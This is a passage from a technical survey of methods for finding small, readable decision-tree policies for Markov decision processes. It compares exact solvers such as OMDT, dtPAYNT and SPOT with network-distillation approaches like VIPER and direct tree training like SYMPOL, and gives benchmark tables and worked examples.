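Tu and Fan repeated the runs with a stronger preference for small trees, set by a penalty of 0.01 per question. At depth 5, JT-CG's mean time fell from 161 to 88 seconds and STreeD's from 381 to 283, because the penalty lets a solver rule out large subtrees early.

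A user can also save computation by accepting a slightly larger tree. The depth-3 trees of CART, a standard greedy method, misclassified 23.5% of the training examples on average, while the best trees of depth 2 misclassified 24.7%. CART also made slightly fewer errors at depth 4 than the best trees of depth 3, and at depth 5 than the best trees of depth 4. On these datasets, one more level compensated for the weaker search, but it doubled the maximum number of leaves a reader would have to check. The comparison covers only errors on the training data.

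### A checklist for the claim "this is NP-hard"

| Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds the best small policy in every environment | Yes, if P ≠ NP and the size limit is part of the input |
| The search will be slow in a particular environment | No, and a trial run there is better evidence |
| Finding the best tree of depth 3 takes exponential time | No, it takes polynomial time if the input lists the states, though possibly with a high exponent |
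| The running time must grow exponentially | Only with a stronger assumption such as the ETH, and a reduction that does not enlarge the problem too much |
| A nearly optimal policy is just as hard to find | Only if a separate theorem covers approximation, as some do for classification trees |
| A tighter size limit makes the search more expensive | No, it can make the search cheaper |
| A readable policy costs more to find than a network | No, because training a network is NP-hard too, so the claim needs evidence about both methods on the task |
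| A solver that is fast on many datasets disproves the theorem | No, because it may still take exponential time on others |

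## Finding the best small tree with exact solvers

The fast solvers for classification trees work on a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy's actions change which states the agent reaches. Since 2023, researchers have built solvers that search for small tree policies directly. These solvers need the complete MDP, with every state, transition probability and reward, but some can prove that no tree of the same depth earns more reward than the one they found.

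### A tree policy as one integer program

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, wrote the search as a single integer program. Their method, OMDT, starts from the linear program for an unrestricted policy, which has a variable x(s, a) for each state s and action a. They drop the factor 1 − γ, so x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s.

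They then add a tree of fixed shape, such as seven questions and eight leaves at depth 3. Four groups of unknowns, each either 0 or 1, describe the tree and its policy:

- b(m, q) is 1 if node m asks question q, such as "is the wear at least 2?"
- d(s, m) is 1 if the answer at node m is "yes" in state s.
- c(t, a) is 1 if leaf t gives action a.
- π(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s.

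Every node asks exactly one question, every leaf gives exactly one action, and the policy takes exactly one action in each state. The answers follow from the questions through the equation

d(s, m) = Σ_q side(s, q) · b(m, q),

where side(s, q) is 1 if the answer to q in state s is "yes". A computer can work out all these values before the search starts.

The next constraint connects the leaves to the policy. Take a leaf t that a state reaches by answering "yes" at node 1 and "no" at node 2. For every state s and action a, the program requires

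d(s, 1) + (1 − d(s, 2)) + c(t, a) − 2 ≤ π(s, a).

If s reaches the leaf and the leaf gives a, the left side is 1, so the policy must take a in s. Otherwise the left side is 0 or less and the constraint has no effect. Finally, x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a) prevents the agent from using any action that the tree doesn't choose. M is 1/(1 − γ), the largest value x can have. For the workshop with one question, M is 10 and the program has 48 unknowns and 75 constraints.

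A general-purpose solver, Gurobi in these experiments, then searches by branch and bound. It first lets the 0-or-1 unknowns take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The solution may not correspond to any tree, but its return is an upper bound on the return a tree can achieve. The solver then fixes some unknowns at 0 or 1, computes a new bound for each case, and discards any case whose bound is below the return of a tree it has already found.

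In the workshop, the first bound is 58.7, the return of the best policy of any size. The relaxed program can set π to one half for both actions in every state, which limits each x to 5, and no x in the best policy exceeds that limit. Fixing the question to "is the wear at least 3?" and the "no" action to "run" lowers the bound only to 57.3, because the relaxation still allows servicing model A and running model B at the "yes" leaf. The bound falls to 49.9, the tree's true return, only when the solver also fixes the "yes" action to "service". Commercial solvers add constraints that tighten such bounds, but the example shows why proving that a tree is the best can take much longer than finding it.

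### How long a proof takes

Vos and Verwer ran OMDT on 13 small MDPs with a limit of two hours on one processor core. For nine of these MDPs, the table gives the mean time in seconds to prove a tree optimal to within 0.01%. A dash means the solver found no proof within two hours. In the frozen lake environments, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes.

| Environment | States | Actions | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
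|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 98 | 3,134 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 4 | 10 | 349 | – | – |
| Shop inventory | 101 | 100 | 453 | 6,597 | 2,533 | 3,548 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 6 | 9 | 258 | 315 | 223 |
| Computer network repair | 256 | 9 | 129 | 5,059 | – | – |
| Blackjack | 533 | 2 | 36 | 72 | 408 | 598 |
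| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | 5 | 1,695 | – | – | – |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 9 | 2,989 | – | – | – |

In most rows, solving takes longer from left to right, so a stricter depth limit usually means less computation with this solver. Glanois and colleagues expected the opposite trade-off. Exceptions can occur because, as Vos and Verwer point out, a deeper tree can come closer to the upper bound, which leaves a smaller gap for the solver to close. The number of states is a poor predictor of solving time. Blackjack has almost four times as many states as the largest frozen lake, yet OMDT solved it at every depth.

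Vos and Verwer scale returns so that a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1. At depth 3, OMDT's trees scored at least 0.92 in eight of the 13 environments, and the solver proved seven trees optimal. In the navigation task, a tree with seven questions did as well as the best policy, while dtCONTROL, a tool that copies a given policy exactly into a tree, needed 68 questions.

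### Solving an easier problem and splitting the search

OMDT puts the environment and the tree into one program, which becomes very large when there are many states. The solver dtPAYNT, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, instead uses a standard MDP algorithm for the environment and a separate SMT solver for the tree. An SMT solver decides whether the unknowns in a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, can take values that make the formula true.

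dtPAYNT keeps a list of sets of trees. At first the list holds one set, which contains every tree of depth k. For each set, the solver goes through these steps:

1. It builds a relaxed MDP in which a state allows an action if at least one tree in the set takes that action there. The best policy for this MDP earns at least as much as any tree in the set.
2. If that policy earns no more than the best tree found so far, dtPAYNT discards the set.
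3. Otherwise, the SMT solver looks for a tree in the set that represents the policy. If it finds one, this becomes the best tree so far. Nothing else in the set can beat it, so dtPAYNT discards the set.
4. If no tree in the set represents the policy, dtPAYNT splits the set in two and adds both halves to the list.

If the search splits a set of policies poorly, the two resulting sets are as hard to discard as the original. When a policy doesn't fit in the tree, the SMT solver can return a small group of conflicting requirements. In the workshop example with a one-question tree, the relaxed policy earns 58.7, and just three states conflict. The policy runs a new model A, services a model A at wear 2, and runs a model B at wear 2. The tree can't represent all three choices because separating the first two states takes a question about wear, and separating the last two takes a question about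 the model.

dtPAYNT then looks for two trees that differ in one parameter and that, between them, give the right action in each conflicting state. "Service if wear ≥ 2, else run" is right in the first two states. Changing its "yes" action to "run" makes it right in the third. The two trees differ only in that action, so the search splits the set there. In the experiments, such a pair almost always existed.

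The solver also searches the depths in increasing order, starting with trees that have no splits, and carries the best tree found so far into the next search. Finding a good tree early lets it discard more sets later. The solver spends at least half of the time limit on the full depth.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPAYNT and OMDT on 21 environments at depths 1 to 8, with a time limit of 20 minutes. Both solvers reached the time limit in most of these 168 cases, so the comparison is mainly between the trees they had found by then. In the ten environments with fewer than 3,000 combinations of state and action, the two performed about equally, and OMDT's trees were slightly better in two. In the other 11, which had up to about 10,000 states and 175,000 combinations, OMDT never found a better tree than dtPAYNT at any depth. In three of them, dtPAYNT's trees came within 1% of the optimum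 while OMDT barely improved on a policy with no questions. OMDT also tended to do worse there as the depth limit rose. When the two solvers reached similar returns, dtPAYNT was usually faster.

### Environments with a million states

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran dtPAYNT at depths 0 to 4 on larger versions of standard benchmarks. The returns in the table use the same scale from 0 to 1. dtCONTROL always scores 1 because it copies an optimal policy.

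| Benchmark | States | dtPAYNT: return | dtPAYNT: questions | dtPAYNT: time | dtCONTROL: questions | dtCONTROL: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-20 | 1 million | 1 | 0 | 547 s | 393,000 | 210 s |
| pnueli-zuck-5 | 308,000 | 1 | 0 | 103 s | 1,258 | 1 s |
| firewire-f-36 | 212,000 | 1 | 14 | 531 s | 12 | 1 s |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 0.76 | 6 | 1,360 s | 144 | 1 s |
| firewire-t-3-600 | 1.1 million | 0.85 | 8 | 3,135 s | 12 | 1 s |

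In the first two benchmarks, dtPAYNT found an optimal policy that needs no questions. It always takes one particular action, or chooses at random where that action isn't available. dtCONTROL needed up to 393,000 questions because the optimal policy it received made many distinctions that didn't affect the return. In the last row, dtPAYNT had a tree with a return of 0.85 after 52 minutes, while dtCONTROL took one second to produce an optimal tree with only four more questions. Running dtCONTROL first therefore takes almost no time and can make the longer search unnecessary.

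On a 6,161-state model of a protocol by which computers reach consensus, dtPAYNT found a tree with 10 questions, while dtCONTROL's tree had about 38 times as many. The smaller tree's return was 0.93 on a scale where random actions score 0 and the optimum scores 1. This means it got 93% of the way from random actions to the optimum, though Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as 93% of optimal performance.

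A search over complete trees fails when every good tree is deep. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtCONTROL built a tree with 236 questions and a depth of 19, and dtPAYNT alone found no small tree with a reasonable return. Andriushchenko and colleagues then used dtPAYNT to shrink the large tree one subtree at a time, keeping the rest of the tree fixed and allowing a total loss of 1%. In 30 minutes, dtPAYNT examined 34 subtrees and replaced 24 with smaller ones. The resulting tree had 22 questions, a depth of 6, and a return of 0.99.

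The same procedure achieved less on a version of the consensus protocol with only 23,000 states, where it took an hour to reduce a tree from 841 questions to 452. The result depended more on how complicated a good policy had to be than on the number of states. Replacing subtrees also gives a weaker guarantee than searching over complete trees. The return stays within the permitted loss, but a much smaller tree with the same return may exist.

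*Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) combines trees learned from optimal policies with an exact search among similar trees. It reports much smaller trees for MDPs well beyond the reach of optimal solvers. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) builds a smaller tree whose return is guaranteed to be within a user-chosen ε of the optimum. The reported trees are orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier tools. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the user sets the return and accepts whatever size results, so the method suits someone who can say how much performance to give up but has no firm limit on size.

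### Improving a tree one step at a time

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, divide the problem in a different way. SPOT starts with some policy and computes V(s), the return from each state s onwards. The value of taking action a once and then following the old policy is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

SPOT then looks for the tree π that maximises Σ_s w(s) Q(s, π(s)), where w(s) is the weight of state s. It computes V for the new tree and repeats. Because V stays fixed during a step, the term for one state doesn't depend on the actions in other states, which removes the difficulty of making decisions in sequence. Each step is therefore like finding the best classification tree for weighted examples.

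SPOT can search faster than OMDT because its solver branches only on the tree's questions, thresholds and leaf actions, whereas OMDT's program also has 0-or-1 unknowns for every state. To bound the return achievable with a set of trees, SPOT's solver allows a different tree from the set for each state. It can then compute the bound by checking which leaves each state could reach, with the states divided among several processors.

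On a benchmark with 4,093 states, one step at depth 3 took Gurobi 11,528 seconds and SPOT's solver 16 seconds on ten cores. On another with 7,958 states, Gurobi had not finished after 14,800 seconds, while SPOT's solver finished in 43 seconds. In two of the nine environments, neither solver finished. These times are for a single step, so they don't show how much faster SPOT is than a complete run of OMDT.

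Choosing the best tree at each step may not lead to the best tree overall. Suppose the workshop's tree is limited to one question and its current policy never services a machine, which earns 39.0. Servicing a worn model A once and then returning to the current policy is a large improvement, so "service if model A" has the highest total among the one-question trees, even with equal weights. But that tree services model A every day, including when it is new, and earns 12.8. Under this policy, running the machine looks better than servicing it in every state, so the next step returns to never servicing. The process alternates between these two trees and never reaches "service if wear ≥ 3", which earns 49.9.

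Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to an optimal policy if the allowed trees can represent one. No one-question tree can represent an optimal policy here, and no allowed tree can whenever the size limit lowers the best possible return. In their experiments, each step adjusted only a random subset of the tree's parameters, half of them on average, and mixed some random actions into the policy it evaluated. This can break such a cycle but isn't guaranteed to. They also limited each step to five minutes and kept the best tree found, so some steps may not have reached their optimum.

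They gave OMDT and SPOT an hour each, and also tried starting SPOT from the tree OMDT found after five minutes. The table shows the returns in five of their nine environments.

| Environment | States | Depth | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT from an OMDT tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer network repair, second version | 256 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | | 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 625 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
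| | | 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| firewire | 4,093 | 3 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| | | 4 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| wlan1 | 6,825 | 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | | 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| csma_2_4 | 7,958 | 3 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| | | 4 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

SPOT without an OMDT tree did better than OMDT in five of the nine environments at depth 3 and in seven at depth 4. Xiong and colleagues also report gains of more than 6,000%, but these come from dividing by an OMDT return close to zero. On the last environment, all three approaches did about as badly as acting at random. dtPAYNT came within 1% of the optimum in 20 minutes on a model of the same protocol with 7,959 states, although the rewards in the two experiments may differ. Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT only with OMDT.

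Reported results for the same solver also vary between papers. In the tiger environment at depth 3, OMDT scored about 0.5 after two hours in the original experiments and 0.81 after one hour in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. A short trial on one's own machine is a better basis for a time budget than either result.

### When to use an exact solver

An exact solver is worth trying when a complete model exists and someone needs to know that no tree of the chosen size is better. Based on Vos and Verwer's solving times, OMDT can often prove that a tree is optimal for models with a few hundred states at depth 1 or 2, and sometimes at depth 3 or 4. For larger models, dtPAYNT is the stronger choice if a small tree with a good return exists.

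It makes sense to compute the best return of any policy first, since linear programming or a similar method finds it quickly and no tree of any size can exceed it. If that optimum is 100 and a tree with three questions achieves 97, further search can add at most 3, and a user satisfied with 97 can stop without proving that no better small tree exists. If the tree achieves only 60, the user can't yet tell whether the depth limit rules out better trees or the search has missed them.

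| Solver | What a finished run proves | What an unfinished run still provides |
|---|---|---|
| OMDT | No tree of this depth earns more, to within 0.01% | A tree with a known return, and an upper bound for all trees of this depth |
| dtPAYNT | No tree of this depth earns more | A tree with a known return, and an upper bound from the sets it has not discarded |
| SPOT | Optimality only if the allowed trees can represent an optimal policy | A tree with a known return |

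The most common failure is that the upper bound stops falling. In the workshop, OMDT could find the best one-question tree immediately and still have a gap of 8.8 between that tree's return and the bound. The gap is the most a better tree could gain, but a better tree may not exist. Raising the depth limit by one can help explain the gap. If a deeper tree soon reaches a much higher return, the old limit may have caused it.

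A second warning sign is a deeper search that finds a worse tree. The best return can't fall as depth increases, because every tree of depth 2 is also available at depth 3. But on tic-tac-toe, OMDT's trees scored 0.61 at depth 2 and 0.43 at depth 3 after two hours, because the solver had explored too little of the larger search space. Starting the deeper search from the shallower tree avoids this loss.

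Memory can also run out before the search begins. OMDT's program for tic-tac-toe at depth 3 already has 61,239 unknowns and 218,175 constraints. At the same depth, a problem with a million states and ten actions would need 80 million constraints just to connect leaves to actions. dtPAYNT doesn't use this program, but it still has to store the states and transitions, which is impossible for most environments with dozens of variables.

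None of these three solvers can work with only a simulator. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents an exact search that can. It runs candidate trees in the environment, uses the recorded runs to rule out others, and finds the tree that reaches a goal in the fewest steps. The environment must be deterministic, and the user has to supply the starting states and a limited set of thresholds.

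## Copying a trained network into a tree, or training the tree directly

Someone who has a simulator but no complete model of the environment usually trains a neural network and then copies it into a tree. The alternative is to train the tree directly in the simulator.

### From behaviour cloning to VIPER

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy a network into a tree. The network controls the simulator for a number of runs, and a program records each state and the network's action. A standard algorithm such as CART then fits a tree to these pairs.

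The recording contains only states that the teacher reaches. In the workshop, the best policy services model A at wear 2, so a recording of it never includes model A at wear 3. If the copy mistakenly lets the wear rise to 3, it has no example of what to do.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by running the copy as well as the teacher. The copy controls the simulator, the teacher gives the action it would have taken in each state the copy reaches, and a new copy learns from all the data collected so far.

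DAgger gives every disagreement with the teacher the same weight. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example that works like a corridor. If there are ten cells on each side of the start, the teacher walks nine cells to the left and turns off to a prize of 33. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher at 10 of its 11 steps but misses the turning and earns nothing. One that always goes right agrees at only one of its 11 steps but reaches a prize of between 32 and 33.

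Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V*(s) − min_a Q*(s, a).

V*(s) is the teacher's return from s, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in s and then following the teacher. The weight is the most that a single wrong action in s can reduce the return. In the workshop, it is 12.6 for a new model B, which nobody should service, but only 1.3 for model A at wear 2, where running the machine one more day does little harm.

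VIPER repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator, starting with the teacher.
2. Record each state with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to the data.
3. Draw a sample from the data in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.

After the last round, it returns the tree that did best in validation.

The bounds on lost return also show why the weights matter. DAgger's bound is roughly u · T · ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the share of steps with a disagreement, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. With 200 steps and 1% disagreement, the bound is 2 if a mistake loses at most 1 unit of reward. If one mistake can lose all 200 units, as when a balanced pole falls over, the bound is 400, which is uninformative because only 200 units can be lost. The weighted version replaces u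 · ε with an average that counts each disagreement by its own weight, so the bound stays small if the copy is right in the critical states.

Neither bound covers VIPER's trees. The proofs need a learner with a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, and Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic. The weight also depends only on the worst action in a state, so it is the same whether the tree picks a slightly wrong action there or a disastrous one. The weights would not help in the corridor. Trying to turn off where there is no turning ends the run with no prize, so every cell has the same weight except the last one at each end, where the weight is 0 because no action changes the return.

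### Where the computing goes

Most of the computation goes into training the teacher network. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained networks for a million simulator steps each. On one graphics processor, training averaged 24 seconds on four simple control tasks and 406 seconds on a lunar landing task with a slower simulator. They tried 60 settings of the training parameters for each task. If every trial took as long as the final run, tuning the lunar landing network took nearly seven hours.

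Copying a network takes few steps compared with training it. Their copies learned from 25 recorded runs, or about 12,500 steps, which is just over 1% of the steps in one training run. VIPER needs more steps because it returns to the simulator in every round. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games.

Fitting the tree is the step that takes the least computation. For 12,500 examples with eight variables, a greedy algorithm tests at most 100,000 thresholds at each level of the tree, or 500,000 across five levels. It is fast because it never revises a split, so it may miss a smaller or more accurate tree. Finding the smallest tree that matches the teacher would be NP-hard even with unlimited access to the teacher's actions.

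### VIPER's trees in 2018 and in later tests

Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that a computer could verify, so their trees could be larger than a human reader would accept. In Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER matched the teacher's perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127, about a sixth of what VIPER needed for 21.

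The other tasks needed trees of very different sizes. A tree with one question scored the full 200 points at balancing a pole on a moving cart. A simplified Pong took 31 nodes. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, took 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

The 31-node tree was small enough to repair. A solver found a starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree to handle that case, and the solver then proved that the policy never loses.

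In later tests with small trees, VIPER did little better than simpler copying. Marton and colleagues used a longer version of the cart-pole task, with a maximum score of 500. VIPER's trees scored 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, while unweighted copies scored 446 and 476. In the lunar landing task, the unweighted copies did slightly better than VIPER's trees. Marton and colleagues liken the unweighted copying to DAgger, but they describe recording only the teacher's runs, which is behaviour cloning.

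Behaviour cloning isn't always as good, however. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compared copies in the form of trees and several other kinds of program. DAgger did better on simple control tasks and simulated robots, and the weighted version did best on Atari games. The copies almost always matched their teachers on the simple tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and games.

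### A good teacher with no good small copy

A copying method can fail even if it finds the tree that best matches the teacher, because the teacher learned its policy without any limit on size. An equally good policy might fit into a much smaller tree. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues found such policies at depth 2 where the optimal policy from a standard tool did not fit into a tree of depth 5. Collecting more data about the tool's policy would not have led to the simpler one.

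The same thing happens with trained networks. Marton and colleagues trained cart-pole networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and both networks earned the full 500 points. Trees copied from the PPO network earned 446 points at depth 5 and 476 at depth 8, while trees copied from the A2C network earned only 295 and 223. A network's return therefore doesn't show how well a tree will copy it, and a deeper tree can do worse than a shallower one.

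When no small tree performs as well as the teacher, the best small tree may have to behave quite differently from it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that travels 50 units along a three-lane road and earns a reward of 1 per unit. The reward is 10% lower in lane 1, and the other two lanes have potholes that each subtract 5. A good teacher weaves between lanes, which takes many questions about position. A tree with no questions should stay in lane 1 and earn 45, but one copied from the teacher takes whichever lane the teacher uses most. If that is lane 2, it hits about 17 potholes and earns roughly −33. In the paper's experiments, VIPER did worse at every depth limit than a method that took the limit into account during training.

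In the workshop, this failure is hard to notice because the copy agrees with the teacher more often than a better tree does. Suppose the best policy is the teacher, the copy is limited to one question, and each recorded run lasts 30 days. The teacher services model A every third day and never services model B. Whichever question the copy uses, "run" is the teacher's more common action on both sides, so the copy never services anything. It agrees with the teacher on 83% of the recorded days and has a return of 39.0. The best one-question tree, "service if wear ≥ 3", has a return of 49.9 but agrees on only 38% of those days.

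DAgger can't find that tree either. In every round, model B spends at least as many days at wear 3 as model A, and the teacher always runs model B at that wear. A copy that splits only on wear will therefore never learn to service at wear 3. VIPER's weights make this worse, since a mistake at wear 3 has a weight of 7.0 for model B and 5.3 for model A. The best small tree services model B unnecessarily in order to treat model A better, but the teacher's actions never include this compromise, so a copy can't learn it from them.

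A user should therefore measure both a copy's return in the simulator and its agreement with the teacher. *MoËT* (2019), which extends VIPER to combinations of trees, reports both, after first increasing the depth of VIPER's trees until their performance stops improving. If a tree at that depth agrees closely with the teacher but still has a low return, using another teacher or training the tree directly is more promising than collecting more data from the same teacher.

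### Soft trees and what they lose

Training a tree directly is difficult because gradient descent needs small changes in the parameters to cause small changes in behaviour. Moving a threshold in the tree from 2.1 to 2.2 leaves most states on the same branch but switches a few to the other one.

Soft decision trees, also known as differentiable trees, avoid the jump. Each question computes a weighted sum of all the variables and turns it into a probability of going left. Every leaf then contributes to the action in proportion to the probability of reaching it. Gradient descent can adjust all the weights, but the result is hard to read. Marton and colleagues show a soft tree for the cart-pole task whose first question uses

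−1.14 s₀ − 0.30 s₁ + 0.94 s₂ + 0.11 s₃ + 0.99,

where the four variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed.

Silva and colleagues (2020) make such a tree readable by keeping one variable per question and sending each state down one branch. In this example, the cart's position and the pole's angle have weights of similar size, so dropping either one removes an important input. The errors also add up, because a state sent down the wrong branch near the top reaches a part of the tree that gradient descent trained for other states. In tests by Marton and colleagues, the soft tree for cart-pole scored 500 before conversion and 128 after.

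### SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with SYMPOL, which collects rewards with an ordinary, readable tree throughout training. Each question in the tree has a numerical score for every variable and tests only the variable with the highest score. The algorithm chooses each action by following a single path to a leaf. When computing gradients, and only then, it ignores the rounding that makes each answer a firm yes or no. This technique, known as a straight-through estimator, makes the gradients approximate.

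SYMPOL trains the tree with PPO, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected. A neural network estimates the expected returns, and it can be as complex as necessary because the tree chooses actions without it after training.

The table shows average returns over 25 test runs, five for each of five trained policies. Higher is better, including among negative numbers.

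| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −205 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 |
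| Average nodes in the tree | – | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | – | 16.5 |

SYMPOL's advantage is clearest on the pendulum, where its trees are smaller than the depth-5 copies and do far better. On mountain car, the copies are as good as the network. On the lunar lander, no readable tree comes close to the network, even when trained directly, and these results can't show whether a better tree of that size exists. The comparison also somewhat favours SYMPOL, because Marton and colleagues tuned its parameters for the tree's return, but tuned the teacher for the network's return and used a fixed number of runs for copying.

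SYMPOL and the depth-8 copies did about equally well on three of five small-grid tasks. On the other two, which had random starting positions or lava to avoid, SYMPOL scored 0.96 and 0.95, while the copies scored 0.85 and 0.80.

Training a readable tree with SYMPOL took only slightly longer than training a network. With the same number of simulator steps, SYMPOL took an average of 29 seconds on the four faster tasks, and the network took 24. On the lunar lander, both took about 400 seconds because the simulator accounted for most of the time. These results are evidence that obtaining a readable policy doesn't have to take much more computation. They are consistent with the hardness theorems, because SYMPOL doesn't guarantee that its tree is the best of its size.

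Training is less stable than for a network, because a change to the top question redirects states throughout the tree. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, and by using larger batches. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best result, the full method averaged 0.99, but without the growing batches it averaged 0.37. SYMPOL's performance also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it. With A2C instead of PPO, its pendulum score fell from −323 to −502, while the network's hardly changed, although *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL as usable with any gradient-based reinforcement learning method.

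Because the tree is the policy itself and not a copy, a reader can rely on it to show how the agent chooses its actions. In one grid task, SYMPOL's agent always reached the goal, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, it solved the new grids, and its tree showed that it had learned to look for the goal.

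### Questions as actions

Topin and colleagues train a network that is equivalent to a tree. They wrap the original task in a larger one, an iterative bounding MDP, in which asking a question about the state is also an action. The network receives only a lower and an upper bound for each variable instead of the state itself.

In the workshop, the bounds on wear start at 0 and 3. The network can test whether the wear is at least 2, which narrows the bounds to either 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. It can then run another test or act. Each test carries a small penalty, which favours short trees, and each real action resets the bounds.

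A program can extract the tree from the trained network. It gives the network the initial bounds, and the first question the network outputs becomes the top of the tree. The program then repeats this step with the bounds for each answer until every branch ends in a real action. The resulting tree makes exactly the same decisions as the network. A user can also limit the tree's depth by forbidding questions after a certain number. Training then searches for a good policy within that limit instead of copying an unlimited one.

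This makes learning harder. A decision that took one step now takes several, and after each real action the network's input returns to the initial bounds, whatever happened to the machine, so the standard estimate of future reward no longer works. Topin and colleagues first correct the estimate by simulating the next series of questions, which roughly doubles the computing time. They then replace the simulation with a second network that receives the full state and is used only to estimate returns during training. The policy still has to act without access to the state, so training it means searching for a memoryless policy in a partially observable MDP, which is NP-hard in general.

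They tested three versions of the method on small tasks. In one task, an agent makes items that require other items. With seven kinds of item, the method and VIPER earned nearly the same return, but VIPER's trees had an average depth of about 6 and the new trees about 4. The difference in depth grew with the number of items, because VIPER copied the more complicated behavior that its unrestricted teacher learned. On the pothole road, where the maximum return is 50, VIPER earned 46.3 without a depth limit, and the three versions earned 45.4, 46.9 and 49.2. The lowest-scoring version used PPO, and its trees had an average depth of only 1, so it had learned little more than to stay in lane 1. Marton and colleagues consider the approach limited to very simple tasks because the wrapped problem is much harder than the original.

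### Choosing between copying and direct training

| Method | Main cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, DAgger or VIPER | Training the teacher | None for greedily fitted trees | The tree agrees with the teacher in most states but earns much less |
| Soft tree, converted afterwards | About the same as training a network | None after the conversion | The return collapses when each question keeps only one variable |
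| SYMPOL | About the same as training a network, plus tuning | The readable tree is exactly the policy that training optimised | Training is unstable or settles on a poor tree |
| Iterative bounding MDP | Longer series of steps and a second network | The tree is exactly equivalent to the network, and can have a depth limit | Training settles on an easy policy, or the wrapped task is too hard |

Copying is a sensible first attempt because someone who needs to know what return is achievable will probably train a network anyway, and copying it into trees of several depths then takes little extra time. If the copies perform much worse than the network, one can train a tree directly with SYMPOL, which takes about as much computation as training a second network. None of these methods can prove that a better small tree doesn't exist. Vos and Verwer found that VIPER's trees, though smaller than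 DAgger's, were not the best possible for their size, but establishing this required a complete model of the environment.

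## Searching for policies written as programs

A decision tree always gives the same action for the same observation, which is not enough for some tasks. In the Karel tasks, a common test for program search, a robot on a grid senses only whether the neighbouring cells are clear and whether it is standing on a marker. To climb a staircase, it must repeat a four-step pattern, which may require different actions in places that look the same to its sensors. A program can do this with a loop, because the line being executed records how far the robot is through the pattern. Other tasks need arithmetic, such as summing recent errors.

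The methods for searching this larger space of programs differ mainly in how they choose which program to try next.

### Imitating a network on a race track

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and colleagues) introduced neurally directed program search, which uses a trained network to guide the search for a program. The resulting programs steer and accelerate a simulated car in the racing game TORCS, using 29 sensors. The search starts from a sketch, a program template in which if-statements choose between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that compares a reading with a target and adds the current error, the total of recent errors and the latest change in the error, each multiplied by a constant. The search finds the conditions for the if-statements and the constants for the controllers.

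One program it found sets the acceleration to

3.97 (0.44 − r) + 0.01 Σ (0.44 − r) + 48.79 (r′ − r),

where r is the latest engine speed, r′ is the one before it, and the sum covers the last five readings. If the car is not almost exactly on the centre line, the target of 0.44 drops to 0.40. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors.

The search goes through these steps:

1. Train a network, drive one lap with it, and record its action in each situation.
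2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate these actions, drive with each, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program and record what the network would have done in each situation, as in DAgger.
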